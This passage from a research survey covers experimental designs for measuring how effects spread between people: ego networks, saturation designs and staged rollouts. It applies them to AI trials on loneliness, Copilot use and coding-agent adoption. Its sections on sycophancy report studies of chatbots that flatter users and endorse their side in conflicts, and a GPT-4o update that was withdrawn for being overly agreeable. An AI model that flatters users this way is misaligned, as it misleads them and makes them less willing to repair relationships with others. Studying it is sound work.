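where σ² is the variance of ε and r is the average fraction of contacts outside a person's own cluster. The quantity b is larger when those outside contacts are concentrated in a few other clusters, or when the fraction outside differs more from person to person. The algorithm starts with everyone in a cluster of their own. It then proposes grouping a random ego with any contacts who are still free, and keeps the group only if that lowers r²/b. Finally, it moves contacts between egos where this lowers r²/b further.

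Liu and colleagues tried the design on the friendships of 1,214 students at five New Jersey middle schools, who had an average of 11 ties each. The data came from an experiment on a programme to reduce conflict between students, which measured whether students wore a wristband given as a reward for good behaviour. They simulated this outcome 2,000 times for each design, with a launch effect of 0.27 and a spillover effect of 0.21. The table shows the typical error of the estimates.

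| Design | Error in launch effect | Error in spillover effect |
|---|---|---|
| Individual assignment | 0.100 | 0.094 |
| LinkedIn's ego clusters | 0.086 | 0.091 |
| Clusters based on communities | 0.078 | 0.217 |
| Ugander and Yin's random clusters | 0.074 | 0.079 |
| Ego clusters of Liu and colleagues | 0.070 | 0.080 |

The new design would need about half as many students as individual assignment to estimate the launch effect equally well, but only about 10% fewer than random clusters would. Random clusters were very slightly better than the new design for estimating the spillover effect.

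All of the designs, including individual assignment, gave estimates that were right on average, because Liu and colleagues generated the outcomes from nearly the same linear model that the regression assumes. They report similar conclusions from other simulations where the model was wrong. Still, the regression has to extrapolate from students with some treated friends to students with only treated friends, and a tipping point in between could make the estimate badly wrong. The regression also leaves out friends of friends. The design treats half of the network, which a cautious developer would not do with an untested system.

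### Ties between ego networks

Without a map of the whole network, researchers can't be sure that the ego networks are separate. If a contact of an untreated ego also knows a treated ego, the analysis counts that contact as unexposed, although the treatment may have reached them. Weinstein and Nevo (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis for contamination in egocentric-network randomized trials with interference*, use the word contamination for such ties, rather than for control participants who obtain the treatment themselves. They show that these ties make the effect on contacts look smaller than it is, provided the treatment doesn't help some contacts and harm others.

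If p is the share of egos treated and π is the true probability that a contact knows at least one treated ego, the correction is

corrected effect = measured effect × (1 − p)/(1 − π)

If the ego networks are separate, π equals p and nothing changes.

Weinstein and Nevo applied this to 150 egos and 263 contacts in Pennsylvania from HPTN 037, an HIV-prevention trial among people who inject drugs. A year later, contacts of trained egos were 7.6 percentage points less likely than contacts of untrained egos to report risky injecting in the past month. To find out whether the training had reached other people, the trial's staff had asked participants about phrases used in it. Four of 22 contacts of untrained egos remembered them, which raises π from 50% to 59% and the estimated effect to 9.3 points. With only 22 people, the true share who had heard of the training could plausibly be between 5%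 and 40%, which would give corrected effects of 8 to 13 points.

When there are no such data, researchers can try different numbers of missing ties. If each contact knew one additional ego on average, the formula would give an effect of about 12.5 points. Weinstein and Nevo report 19.4 points for this case, but their formula would give that result only with nearly two additional egos per contact.

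Ties between egos can also bias the direct effect if training works better or worse for someone who knows another trained person. If it works 1.5 times as well for such a person, using the recall data lowers the estimated direct effect from 11.6 to 10.5 points. When Weinstein and Nevo account for chance and for uncertainty about the ties, almost all of their intervals for both effects include zero. Any benefit to contacts was probably larger than the original comparison suggested, but the trial doesn't establish that there was one. If a developer were testing for harm, the same underestimate would make a system look safer than it is.

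### A possible test of a companion chatbot

Suppose a developer has a new version of a companion chatbot, which people talk to as they would to a friend. The developer recruits users, and each user brings three friends or relatives who don't use the chatbot. A coin toss for each user decides whether they get the new version or keep the current one. After a few weeks, researchers ask the friends and relatives how lonely they feel and how often they quarrel with the user.

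Measuring a user's friends and relatives as well as the user would show whether the new version affects people close to its users. A husband might feel lonelier because his wife now confides in the chatbot, or quarrel with her less because talking to it has already calmed her down. A test that measured only users would miss both effects. If the friends and relatives don't know which version the user has, their opinion of the new version can't bias their answers.

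Fang and colleagues give a formula for the number of egos needed, who here are the chatbot's users. Suppose the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation on the users' friends and relatives, and the correlation between people around the same user is 0.1, close to the 0.115 in HPTN 037. The formula gives about 1,140 users, but it includes the control users in the comparison group, and people who seek out a companion chatbot may be lonelier than their relatives to begin with. Comparing friends and relatives only with each other takes about 1,260 users and 3,770 friends and relatives. With 110 users, the median size of the AI trials that Paskov and colleagues looked at, the developer could reliably detect only an effect more than three times as large.

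To limit ties between ego networks, the developer could recruit users from different towns and ask the people those users bring whether they know anyone else in the study. It could also copy the recall test from HPTN 037 by giving the new version a distinctive phrase and asking the friends and relatives of control users whether they have heard it. A problem that is harder to solve is that users who can bring three friends or relatives are probably less isolated than many others, so the developer would learn little about the loneliest users and the few people they still see.

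The test would also miss effects two or more steps away, such as a quarrel the husband then has with a colleague. It could not show a change in norms either, such as people coming to expect their friends to take problems to a chatbot first.

Tipping points would be just as hard to see. A sister might stop organizing family dinners only once several relatives no longer come, but in this test only one relative has the new version. Giving it to three relatives and observing the sister would reveal this effect within one family, but not whether the habit would spread to other families after a launch.

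## Experiments that vary the share of people treated

The share of families that have the system may affect whether a habit spreads to other families after a launch, but an ego-network test does not vary this share. A saturation design does, by giving the system to different shares of different groups at the same time. A staged rollout increases the share over time within one population.

### Saturation designs

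Hudgens and Halloran showed in 2008 how a saturation design can measure several effects at once. The experimenter randomly assigns each group a treated share, such as 0%, 25%, 50% or 75%, then treats that share of its members, chosen at random. A trial in Honduras, *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, randomly assigned villages a "dosage" of a health programme before choosing which households in each village would receive it. The French study of job-placement help, described earlier, also used a saturation design. Like a comparison of whole groups, the design assumes that people influence only others in their own group.

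Suppose a developer tests a companion chatbot in schools and asks pupils whether they often feel lonely. Pupils who have the chatbot spend less time with their friends, so some of those friends become lonelier too.

| Treated share in the school | Lonely pupils among those with the chatbot | Lonely pupils among those without it | Lonely pupils overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 10% | 10% |
| 25% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
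| 50% | 17% | 13% | 15% |
| 75% | 20% | 16% | 19% |

At a treated share of 50%, the developer can read off three effects:

- The direct effect compares pupils with and without the chatbot at the same schools: 17 − 13 = 4 points.
- The spillover effect compares pupils without it at these schools with pupils at schools where nobody has it: 13 − 10 = 3 points.
- The total effect compares pupils who have it with pupils at schools where nobody has it: 17 − 10 = 7 points, the sum of the other two.

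The total effect at 50% differs from the launch effect because half of each pupil's schoolmates still lack the chatbot. An individually randomized test inside these schools would show an effect of 4 points at every treated share. The saturation design also shows that spillover grows faster than the treated share, from 1 point to 3 and then 6. Overall loneliness rises by 2, 3 and 4 points from one row to the next. If it rose by another 5 points between the last row and a full launch, it would reach 24%, a launch effect of 14 points. That 5-point rise is a guess unless the developer also gives the chatbot to everyone in some schools.

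Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2017) showed in *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference* that varying the share of people treated between groups lets researchers measure how the effects depend on that share, but makes the simple comparison between treated people and people in untreated groups less precise. An experimenter who wants to measure only the launch effect should therefore use only shares of 0% and 100%, which is ordinary cluster randomization.

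Spillover is also harder to detect than the direct effect. The developer can measure the direct effect by comparing pupils at the same school, but measuring spillover means comparing schools, whose pupils also differ in loneliness for other reasons. With 500 pupils per school and an intracluster correlation of 0.05, as in the earlier example of an AI tutor, five schools with 50% of pupils treated would be enough to detect the direct effect of 4 points reliably. Detecting the spillover of 6 points at a treated share of 75% would take nearly 30 schools at that share and as many at 0%. Detecting the spillover of 1 point at 25% would take about 770 schools at 25% and another 770 at 0%. Treating a small share of pupils is the cautious choice for an untested system, but it also makes harm to other people harder to detect.

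The share of people treated in an experiment's sample may differ from the share treated in the whole community. Baird and colleagues mention a study that sampled every fourth household in a neighbourhood and offered the treatment to 80% of those, so only 20% of all households received the offer. Similarly, if a fifth of a school's pupils use a developer's chatbot and half of those users get the new version, only 10% of all pupils have it. People may also be more willing to take up an offer when more of those around them have received it, in which case part of the difference in outcomes between low-share and high-share groups comes from greater use.

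### Staged rollouts and the straight line

Unlike a saturation design, which needs separate groups, a staged rollout needs only one population and its average outcome. Online platforms raise the treated share in steps mainly to catch bugs and bad reactions early. LinkedIn runs more than 5,000 experiments a year and rolls all of them out this way, according to *Modeling Interference Using Experiment Roll-out* (Boyarsky, Namkoong and Pouget-Abadie, 2023). AI developers also release models in stages.

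In the linear model, as Trencséni shows, the average outcome rises in a straight line with the treated share *p*:

average at share p = average at share 0 + p × launch effect

In the earlier posting example, treating 10% of users adds 5.5 posts per treated user and 0.5 per untreated user, so the overall average rises by 1 post, a tenth of the launch effect. Unlike the difference in means, this average includes the spillover.

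Two treated shares are therefore enough to estimate the launch effect:

launch effect = (second average − first average) ÷ (second share − first share)

If the average outcome is 1.01 when 10% of people have the system and 1.05 when 50% do, the launch effect is 0.04 ÷ 0.40 = 0.10. The developer doesn't need to know who is connected to whom.

Yu, Airoldi and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Total Treatment Effect in Randomized Experiments with Unknown Network Structure*, explain why the developer doesn't need a map of who talks to whom. They define a person's influence as the effect of treating that person on their own outcome plus the effects on everyone else's outcomes. The average influence is the launch effect. When a developer treats a random tenth of the population, the total change in outcomes is the sum of the treated people's influences, and dividing it by the number of people treated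 estimates the average. This works like an opinion poll, which estimates an average from a random sample. The effects can be negative, differ for every pair of people and travel through several contacts, as long as the effects of treating different people add together.

Yu and colleagues use the average outcome before the experiment, when 0% of people are treated, as the first reading. They prove that without such a reading, no method that weights people's outcomes only by their own assignment can be right on average, unless people who influence each other always have the same assignment.

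A few extreme people can distort an estimate from a small sample, as in a poll. The estimate becomes reliable when the treated share is well above *d*²/*n*, where *n* is the population size and *d* is the largest number of people any one person affects. If *d* is 100 in a population of a million, the developer needs to treat well over 1% of people for this guarantee to apply. If *d* is 1,000, no share is large enough, although the estimate may still be good.

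### Drift and updates during the rollout

The two readings come from different dates, and the outcome may have changed in between for other reasons. If the baseline in the example drifts up by 0.01, the second average becomes 1.06 and the estimate becomes 0.05 ÷ 0.40 = 0.125 instead of 0.10. The error is the drift divided by the difference between the shares, so it grows as the shares get closer together. With shares of 1% and 5%, the same drift would add 0.25 to the estimate, two and a half times the true effect.

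In a large population, drift is a much bigger problem than chance. Suppose a million users write 200 posts a month each, with the random variation usual for counts of that size. A rollout from 0% to 10% would estimate a true launch effect of 10 posts with a standard error of about 0.2. But if everyone posted 1% more that month, the estimate would rise by 20 posts, to three times the true effect.

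Trencséni found the same result in simulations: the two-share estimate was close to the launch effect when nothing else changed, but far off after a small drift. An ordinary A/B test avoids this problem because it observes both groups at the same time. Trencséni also tried a method that needs only one period. It estimates how strongly users respond to their friends' posts, counting only the changes that the random treatment caused, and then calculates the launch effect from the friendship map. Drift did not affect this method, but it failed when a fifth of the recorded friendships were wrong.

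Adding more stages does not necessarily expose the problem, because the treated share still rises over time. Suppose a system has no effect, the developer releases it to another 10% of users each week, and the outcome drifts up by 0.01 a week. Plotted against the treated share, the weekly averages form a straight line that implies a launch effect of 0.10.

Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu (2022), in *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge*, suggest measuring and subtracting the drift in people whom the treatment never affects during the rollout. The developer needs people whom the rollout cannot reach, such as those in schools with a treated share of 0% in a saturation design, because the change in the control group also includes spillover.

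Updating the model mid-rollout causes another error, because the two readings then come from different systems. Suppose the first version has a launch effect of 0.10, and the developer replaces it with one whose launch effect is 0.16 before raising the share of people treated from 10% to 50%. Without drift, the averages are 1.01 and 1.08, so the estimate is 0.07 ÷ 0.40 = 0.175, which is larger than the effect of either version.

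### Responses that are not a straight line

The average outcome stops following a straight line when influences interact, as with the friends who encourage each other if both use the chatbot. When each person has it with probability *p*, the chance that both do is *p*². Cortez and colleagues generalize this to effects that depend on up to *k* people at once. The average outcome is then a polynomial:

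average at share p = c₀ + c₁p + c₂p² + … + cₖpᵏ

The launch effect is c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ. To find it, the developer needs a baseline and *k* stages, but still doesn't need a map of the ties between users.

The loneliness figures follow such a curve with *k* = 2. Suppose the developer had measured the first three averages, 10%, 12% and 15%, by releasing the chatbot in stages instead of varying the share between schools. The only curve of this type through the three points predicts 3 × 10 − 8 × 12 + 6 × 15 = 24% at full launch, so the launch effect is 14 points. A straight line through the readings at 0% and 50% would give a launch effect of 10 points.

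The curve is also far more sensitive to error than the straight line. If the last average came out at 15.5% by chance, the curve's estimate of the launch effect would rise from 14 points to 17, while the straight line's would rise only from 10 to 11. The curve is much more sensitive when few people have the system. With stages at 5% and 10%, an error of 0.01 percentage points in the last average would change the curve's estimate by 1.9 points.

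Cortez and colleagues give the example of a feature for groups of up to five people, which could require *k* = 5. They separately describe a LinkedIn rollout in five stages, at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%. Five stages are just enough for this feature in principle, but the formula would multiply any error in the 1% measurement by almost ten million. When the right *k* is unknown, Cortez and colleagues recommend choosing a low one, accepting some bias to keep the estimate usable. The method did well in their simulations, but these left out random noise in people's outcomes.

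Testing at two treated shares can still give a good estimate of the launch effect when the response curves only gently as the share rises. When Trencséni simulated users who respond less and less to each additional post, two shares gave nearly the right launch effect. The estimate can be far off when there is a tipping point. In the earlier population that tips when about a third of people have the system, measurements at 1% and 30% would imply a launch effect of about 5 percentage points, when the true effect is 96. Cortez and colleagues say their method does not generally cover such thresholds either.

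### Choosing a model of influence from the rollout

Experimenters often have several theories about who influences whom. Boyarsky and colleagues use the stages of a rollout to choose between them:

1. Leave out one stage.
2. Fit each model to the other stages.
3. Use each model to predict every person's outcome in the missing stage, and record the average squared error.
4. Repeat for every stage, and choose the model with the smallest average error.

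A model that ignores spillover predicts no change in control users as the treated share grows. If their outcomes do change, a model with the right ties should predict them better. The experimenter needs a map of ties for each theory but doesn't have to know beforehand which theory is correct.

Boyarsky and colleagues tested whether the method could pick the correct model from three options, which assumed the true network, a wrong network or no interference. They simulated an advertising market with 1,000 participants and five stages, the last of which treated 50%. The method chose wrongly in 12.6% of the simulations when the treated share rose in equal steps, and in 81.2% when half of the participants were treated in all five stages, so it needed changes in the share to distinguish the models. In two harder settings, it was wrong in about 19% and 20% of cases. Standard cross-validation, which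 leaves out randomly chosen participants instead of whole stages, did better in one of these settings, with 11% wrong.

The candidate models and the range of shares tested limit how good the choice of model can be. Boyarsky and colleagues point out that if interference began only when 51% of people had the treatment, a rollout to 50% would not reveal it. They also warn that effects on online platforms are often too small to tell similar models apart, although in many of their simulations such models gave similar launch effects.

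### Effects that are slower than the stages

All these estimates assume that each stage lasts long enough for influence to finish spreading. In the posting example with an amplification of 0.9, the launch effect of 50 posts takes weeks to build up if influence travels one step a day. Suppose the developer treats 10% of users for one week and 50% the next. Using the averages on the last day of each week, the developer would estimate a launch effect of only 29 posts. If the outcome were a harm, this underestimate would be falsely reassuring, even without drift or a tipping point.

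*Causal Message Passing for Experiments with Unknown and General Network Interference* (Shirani and Bayati, 2023) uses the speed at which outcomes change to predict where they will settle. In its model, each person sends everyone else a "message" in each period, based on the sender's latest outcome, treatment and personal characteristics. A person's next outcome is a weighted sum of these messages plus random variation. The experimenter doesn't know the weights but assumes they are random draws from a bell-shaped distribution. In a large population, individual differences average out, so a short equation can describe how the average outcome changes from one period to the next. A simple version predicts each period's average from the current treated share, the previous average and the product of the two. After fitting the equation, the experimenter can project the average outcome with everyone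 treated and with no one treated.

The posting example with an amplification of 0.5 shows why this can work. When 10% of users get the feature, average posting rises by 0.5 posts in the first period and by another 0.25 in the second. If each increase is half of the one before, the total will be 1 post, which implies a launch effect of 10 posts. The developer can calculate this after two periods, without waiting for the spread to finish.

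The shortcut is just as vulnerable to drift. If posting would have risen by 0.1 posts per period anyway, which is only 0.05% when people write 200 posts, the developer sees increases of 0.6 and 0.35 and wrongly calculates a launch effect of 14.4. The method also cannot predict a harm that begins only after months of use, because the early averages don't reflect it.

Shirani and Bayati report that simulations on several kinds of network, including one built from Facebook friendships, supported their theory. Tan and colleagues later used data from real experiments to compare the method, which does not use the network, with others that do. *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems* (Overman, Shirani and Bayati, 2026) cites this comparison as validation.

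### Platforms where some accounts are AI agents

Overman and colleagues extend causal message passing to platforms where some accounts belong to AI agents and the experimenter cannot tell which. A change might benefit the agents and harm the people, or the reverse, so the average over all accounts could hide both effects. They aim to estimate the launch effect on people alone, including any influence that reaches them through the AI accounts.

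The experimenter doesn't need to identify any individual account, only to have a classifier that gives each one a probability of being human. In a large group of accounts, the average of these probabilities is close to the share of people in the group. The model for a group's average outcome is

average = h·a₁ + (1 − h)·a₂ + [h·b₁ + (1 − h)·b₂]·s + influence from the platform

where *h* is the share of people in the group and *s* is its treated share. The numbers a₁ and a₂ are the baseline outcomes of people and AI accounts, and b₁ and b₂ are the direct effects on them. The influence from the platform depends on the treated share and the previous average outcome of all accounts.

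Comparing groups with different shares of people separates the two effects. Suppose the treatment directly raises the average outcome by 0.32 in a group that is 80% human and lowers it by 0.22 in one that is 20% human. A straight line through these two points gives a direct effect of 0.50 in a group that is entirely human. The full method sorts accounts into groups that differ in both their share of people and how long their members have had the treatment, then fits the equation to all the groups. It then projects what people's outcomes would be if every account were treated and if none were.

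Overman and colleagues tested this on a simulated dating forum with 200 users, half of them "humans" and half bots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the responses of both, with instructions to make the humans optimistic and fond of success stories, and the bots cynical and put off by them. In each round, every user saw four discussion threads, and the outcome was the number they replied to or liked. The treatment replaced one of the four threads with a story about a happy couple who had met on the platform. After four rounds without treatment, 20% of users received it for four rounds, then 50%, then 80%. Because this was a simulation, the researchers could also run the forum with everyone treated and with no one treated to find the true effects.

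Averaged over ten runs, the treatment raised engagement by 0.505 among the humans and lowered it by 0.418 among the bots, so the average over all users rose by only 0.043. The difference in means and the other existing methods all gave estimates near zero. With a classifier that misclassified about 2% of accounts, the new method's average error over the 12 rounds was 0.037, and its estimate in the final round was 0.061 too low. The final estimate was 0.062 too high when the classifier misclassified about 8% of accounts, and 0.159 too low when it misclassified about 1%. Overman and colleagues explain that a more accurate classifier leaves fewer mixed groups to compare.

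The simulation tests the estimation method, not how people behave, because the two kinds of simulated user were instructed to react in opposite ways. The classifier scores also don't fully match the theory, which requires that 70% of accounts with a score of 0.7 be human. With the worst of the three classifiers, about 97% were. The estimates still came close, but ten runs with 200 users can't show how well the method would handle a real classifier's mistakes. The fitted equation also gives people and AI accounts the same sensitivity to others, although the paper's assumptions allow them to differ. If people are more easily influenced than bots, the method would understate the part of an effect that reaches them through other accounts.

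## Trials and usage records: do the effects of AI pass between people?

An AI system can usually affect someone who doesn't use it only by changing a user's behavior in a way that reaches that person. Most large randomized trials with AI users measure only the users. They can show whether AI changes how people intend to treat others, but rarely how those others are affected. Interviews with students and records of who takes up AI tools cover more of what happens between people, but without random assignment they can't establish its cause.

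### Loneliness and time with other people

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and assigned each person individually to one of nine conditions. Each condition combined a way of talking (typing, speaking to a neutral voice or speaking to a more expressive one) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or the participant's choice). The trial measured loneliness, time spent socializing, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use of it.

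In the March 2025 version of the paper, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely at the end than people who typed, after an adjustment for how long each person used the chatbot. That adjustment partly undoes the randomization, because the voices led people to talk for longer (6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice, compared with 4.4 by text). In a revised abstract, the researchers report no significant effects of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier at the end, socialized less and depended on it more, even after accounting for how they had started. But this is a correlation, and some of them may have turned to the chatbot because their month was going badly.

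Average loneliness and socializing both fell slightly over the four-week trial, but there was no group without a chatbot, and Fang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could therefore explain the changes. They also reported outcomes only for the participants, not for their friends and families.

This is a particular problem for socializing, because socializing takes two people. Suppose a chatbot leads each user to skip one in ten of the evenings they would have spent with a friend. If only one of two friends has the chatbot, they lose 10% of their evenings together. If both have it and skip evenings independently, they lose 19%. A small trial would find only the 10% loss and count it only for the user, although the friend misses the same evenings.

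Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* describes an experiment that raises a similar problem. Participants spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. The chatbot and the stranger reduced participants' loneliness by about the same amount, while the other two activities did not reduce it. But a conversation between two people can help both of them. If the stranger's loneliness fell by as much as the participant's, the human conversation reduced loneliness about twice as much in total as the chatbot conversation.

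### Agreeable chatbots and personal conflicts

Experiments on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and take their side, provide better causal evidence about how AI changes people's intentions towards each other. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three such experiments, with 2,405 participants in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers assigned each person individually to a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of the person's actions.

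People who talked to the agreeable chatbot were 25% more convinced that they had been in the right. They were also 10% less willing to apologize or take other steps to repair the relationship, a drop of 0.49 points on a seven-point scale. In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined being in a conflict and read a single reply. Willingness to repair the relationship fell by 28% in one and 21% in the other. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 75% apologized or admitted fault after disapproving replies, compared with 50% after agreeable ones.

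Those messages are the study's closest evidence of an effect on someone else. The imagined conflicts involved no other person, and for the real ones the researchers measured what users intended to do, but not whether they did it or how the friend or partner felt afterwards. If people acted on such intentions, their partners and friends would receive fewer apologies. An ordinary A/B test might favour the agreeable chatbot, because participants rated its answers more highly and were 13% more willing to use it again. In 2025, OpenAI released an overly agreeable update to GPT-4o, one of its chatbot models, to the public before withdrawing it.

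Tappin objects to the study's comparison of an agreeable chatbot with a less agreeable one. In one experiment, the researchers told the less agreeable chatbot to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Without a chatbot, few people would take a quarrel to someone with those instructions. They would more likely talk to a spouse or a friend, who might take their side at least as readily as the agreeable chatbot. The study also found that AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but those humans were strangers online and advice columnists. Tappin accepts that the study measured the difference between the two kinds of chatbot well, but the study doesn't show how chatbots affect people who would otherwise have confided in someone they know.

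The objection matters less to a developer choosing between two versions of a chatbot, because the experiments give useful evidence on how the versions differ. It matters more to a government asking whether chatbots have made people less forgiving, since answering that requires knowing what people did before they had chatbots. What people would do without a chatbot may also change as adoption grows. In a small trial, people in the control group can still call a friend, but Tappin notes that if nearly everyone uses a chatbot, that friend may be busy with their own.

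Cheng and colleagues have replied to a similar question from Meng, though not to Tappin. In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), Meng asked how the findings should be interpreted and, according to excerpts on a blog by Simanaitis (2026), pointed out that humans are also likely to be sycophantic. In a response under the same title, Cheng and colleagues agree that no single human baseline is perfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outside opinion. They chose people with no stake in the conflict as the baseline because users often regard AI as objective. They call it "an open question" whether close friends or relatives would have been more or less agreeable than the AI.

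A later study, *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), shares two authors with the *Science* paper but replaced the disapproving chatbot with a neutral one. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with an agreeable chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral chatbot did. This gives Tappin's objection some support, since part of the difference in the *Science* study may have come from the disapproving chatbot making people more apologetic. It doesn't settle the matter, because blaming someone is not the same as being unwilling to apologize. Cheng and colleagues had also found that people often read neutral replies as quiet agreement, which would make the agreeable and neutral chatbots more alike than they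 seem.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. They assigned each person to an agreeable chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged the user's views, or none. Those with a chatbot discussed a personal topic with it every other day. By the end, people with the agreeable chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They also felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, while this gap remained larger for people with the neutral chatbot.

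The agreeable chatbot had no detectable effect on how much time people spent with others. If the four groups were about equal in size, the trial could have missed a reduction of up to about 0.18 standard deviations. It therefore rules out a large withdrawal from social life within three weeks, but not a small or slow one. In a separate experiment with 592 people, one conversation with the agreeable chatbot left people feeling they had already talked enough about their problem. They also expected it to take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the problem. A user might therefore confide less in the people close to them, but the experiment measured only expectations. These studies don't show whether friends and relatives noticed any change.

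### Microsoft's Copilot trial

Workplaces are a promising place to look for influence between people because firms have records of who works with whom. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms for up to six months. Each firm recruited workers and gave a random half of them a licence for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Outlook, Word and Teams. An earlier report on the trial, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), covered just over 6,000 workers at 56 firms. Microsoft recorded how long people spent on email, documents and meetings but not what they wrote or said.

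Workers with a Copilot licence spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, out of an average of 11.7, but their time in meetings did not change significantly. Dillon and colleagues suggest that workers can change how they handle email on their own, but need their colleagues' agreement to change a meeting. The median worker had only one close coworker with a licence.

Colleagues could have noticed some of the changes. In the earlier report, licence holders read 6% more of their colleagues' documents while these were still being edited, which the researchers interpret as giving feedback. Licence holders were also slightly more likely to join meetings late and leave early. This is causal evidence that an AI tool changed how workers dealt with each other, but neither report shows whether the colleagues' own work got better or worse.

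To look for team effects, Dillon and colleagues identified each worker's closest coworkers from emails, meetings and shared documents. They then estimated the effect of a licence separately for workers with an above-median and a below-median share of licensed coworkers. None of the differences between the two groups was statistically significant:

| Effect of having a licence | Fewer coworkers with licences | More coworkers with licences |
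|---|---|---|
| Weekly time on email | −1.16 hours | −1.43 hours |
| Weekly time in meetings | +0.13 hours | +0.03 hours |
| Time to complete a shared document | −18 hours | −54 hours |

The result for shared documents does not rule out a large team effect. The time saved was three times as large where more coworkers had licences, but the gap of 36 hours has a standard error of roughly 30 hours if the two estimates are independent. The result for meetings is more precise, but even in the group with more licensed coworkers, on average only 37% of a worker's close coworkers had a licence. If teams change how they run meetings only once half of their members have Copilot, most of these teams may have been below that threshold. Dillon and colleagues warn that the experiment may have been unable to detect team-level effects.

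The comparison also can't show whether coworkers' licences affect people who have none, and more licences wouldn't change that. It tests only whether a licence does more for its holder when coworkers have one too. If licensed coworkers sent clearer documents, for example, treated and control workers would benefit alike, so the benefit would cancel out in both columns.

The trial's data might still be used to detect such spillover, because the lottery randomly decided which of a worker's coworkers in the study got licences. The overall share of coworkers with licences was not random, since it also depended on which workers each firm recruited and on licences given out in other ways. But two control workers might each have had four close coworkers in the lottery, one of whom won in the first worker's case and three in the second's. Comparing many such workers would show whether their coworkers'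 licences had affected them.

Some control workers obtained Copilot anyway, and both groups could use other AI tools such as ChatGPT. This makes a licence look less effective than it is. It could also hide influence between people if workers without a licence learned from colleagues to use a different tool.

### Asking colleagues for help

When one person uses an AI tool, it can affect colleagues by leaving them out of the work. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked 248 US office workers to imagine working on a presentation due that day. Each person read ten short scenarios, usually eight in which they had used AI for a task and two in which they had not, and rated how much they would value, seek and use a particular colleague's feedback. The researchers randomized which AI scenarios each person saw, and analyzed 2,444 ratings.

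AI use lowered the intention to seek help by an average of 0.24 points on a five-point scale. The reduction depended on the task:

| Task | Reduction when the worker had used AI | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming ideas | 0.41 | yes |
| Getting feedback on the work | 0.26 | yes |
| Getting reassurance | 0.17 | no |
| Looking up information | 0.12 | no |

Participants were also 0.31 points more willing to ask for help when colleagues could see their conversation with the AI than when it was private. Because the scenarios were divided about equally between visible and private use, the two results together imply a reduction of about 0.39 points for private use and 0.09 for visible use. Some participants explained that a colleague who had seen the conversation would already know the context and could tell that they had tried to solve the problem themselves. How a firm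 sets up an AI tool could therefore matter more for colleagues than whether its workers use AI at all.

The study always showed a task without AI first, and people's interest in help declined very slightly from one scenario to the next. If that decline was steady, it would explain only about 0.02 points of the difference, and the analysis adjusted for it. More importantly, the experiment measured intentions in imagined situations, and workers who say they would ask for help might not do so when they are busy. The participants also all used AI at least a few times a week and did not distrust it, so the result may not hold for more reluctant users.

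When AI answers a worker's question, the worker needs less help from colleagues, which isn't necessarily harmful. A colleague gets fewer interruptions, but might also lose a chance to learn something or to get to know the person asking. To find out which effect is larger, an experiment would have to follow the colleagues as well.

### Groups of people with bots among them

A few laboratory experiments have assigned whole groups of people to conditions with or without AI, though the AI was much simpler than a modern chatbot. Christakis (2023), in *We need to focus more on the social effects of AI*, describes one with 1,024 people in 64 groups. People could contribute to a shared good or give nothing and still benefit from what others gave. At first, more than 60% contributed. When the researchers added a few bots that never did their share, cooperation eventually collapsed. When they added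 cooperative bots instead, people became more cooperative.

The experiment shows that a few automated participants can change how people in a group treat one another. It doesn't separate people's reactions to the bots from their reactions to other people who had stopped contributing. The participants believed the bots were human, so the result may not apply to a chatbot that people know is a machine.

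Christakis also describes a driving experiment in which the AI assists people rather than posing as one of them. Participants repeatedly played a game in which two cars drive towards each other and one has to give way. When people could leave the decision to swerve to an automatic system, they became less likely to take turns giving way, and they crashed more often when they later drove without the system. A test of individual users would miss this kind of change in cooperative norms. However, a driving game with immediate payoffs is very different from sharing an office or a home.

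### Coding agents at Microsoft and the problem of similar peers

Usage records cover far more people than most trials, and they capture real behaviour. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers, in part to see who took up GitHub Copilot CLI between January and April 2026. The tool is a coding agent that engineers control by typing commands. Each week, for every engineer who had not yet tried it, the researchers recorded how many of the people around them had used it in the previous 14 days.

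| People around the engineer | Increase in the odds of trying the tool that week |
|---|---|
| At least a quarter of code-review peers had used it | 54% |
| More than a quarter of those under the same manager's manager had used it | 216% |
| The direct manager had used it | 82% |

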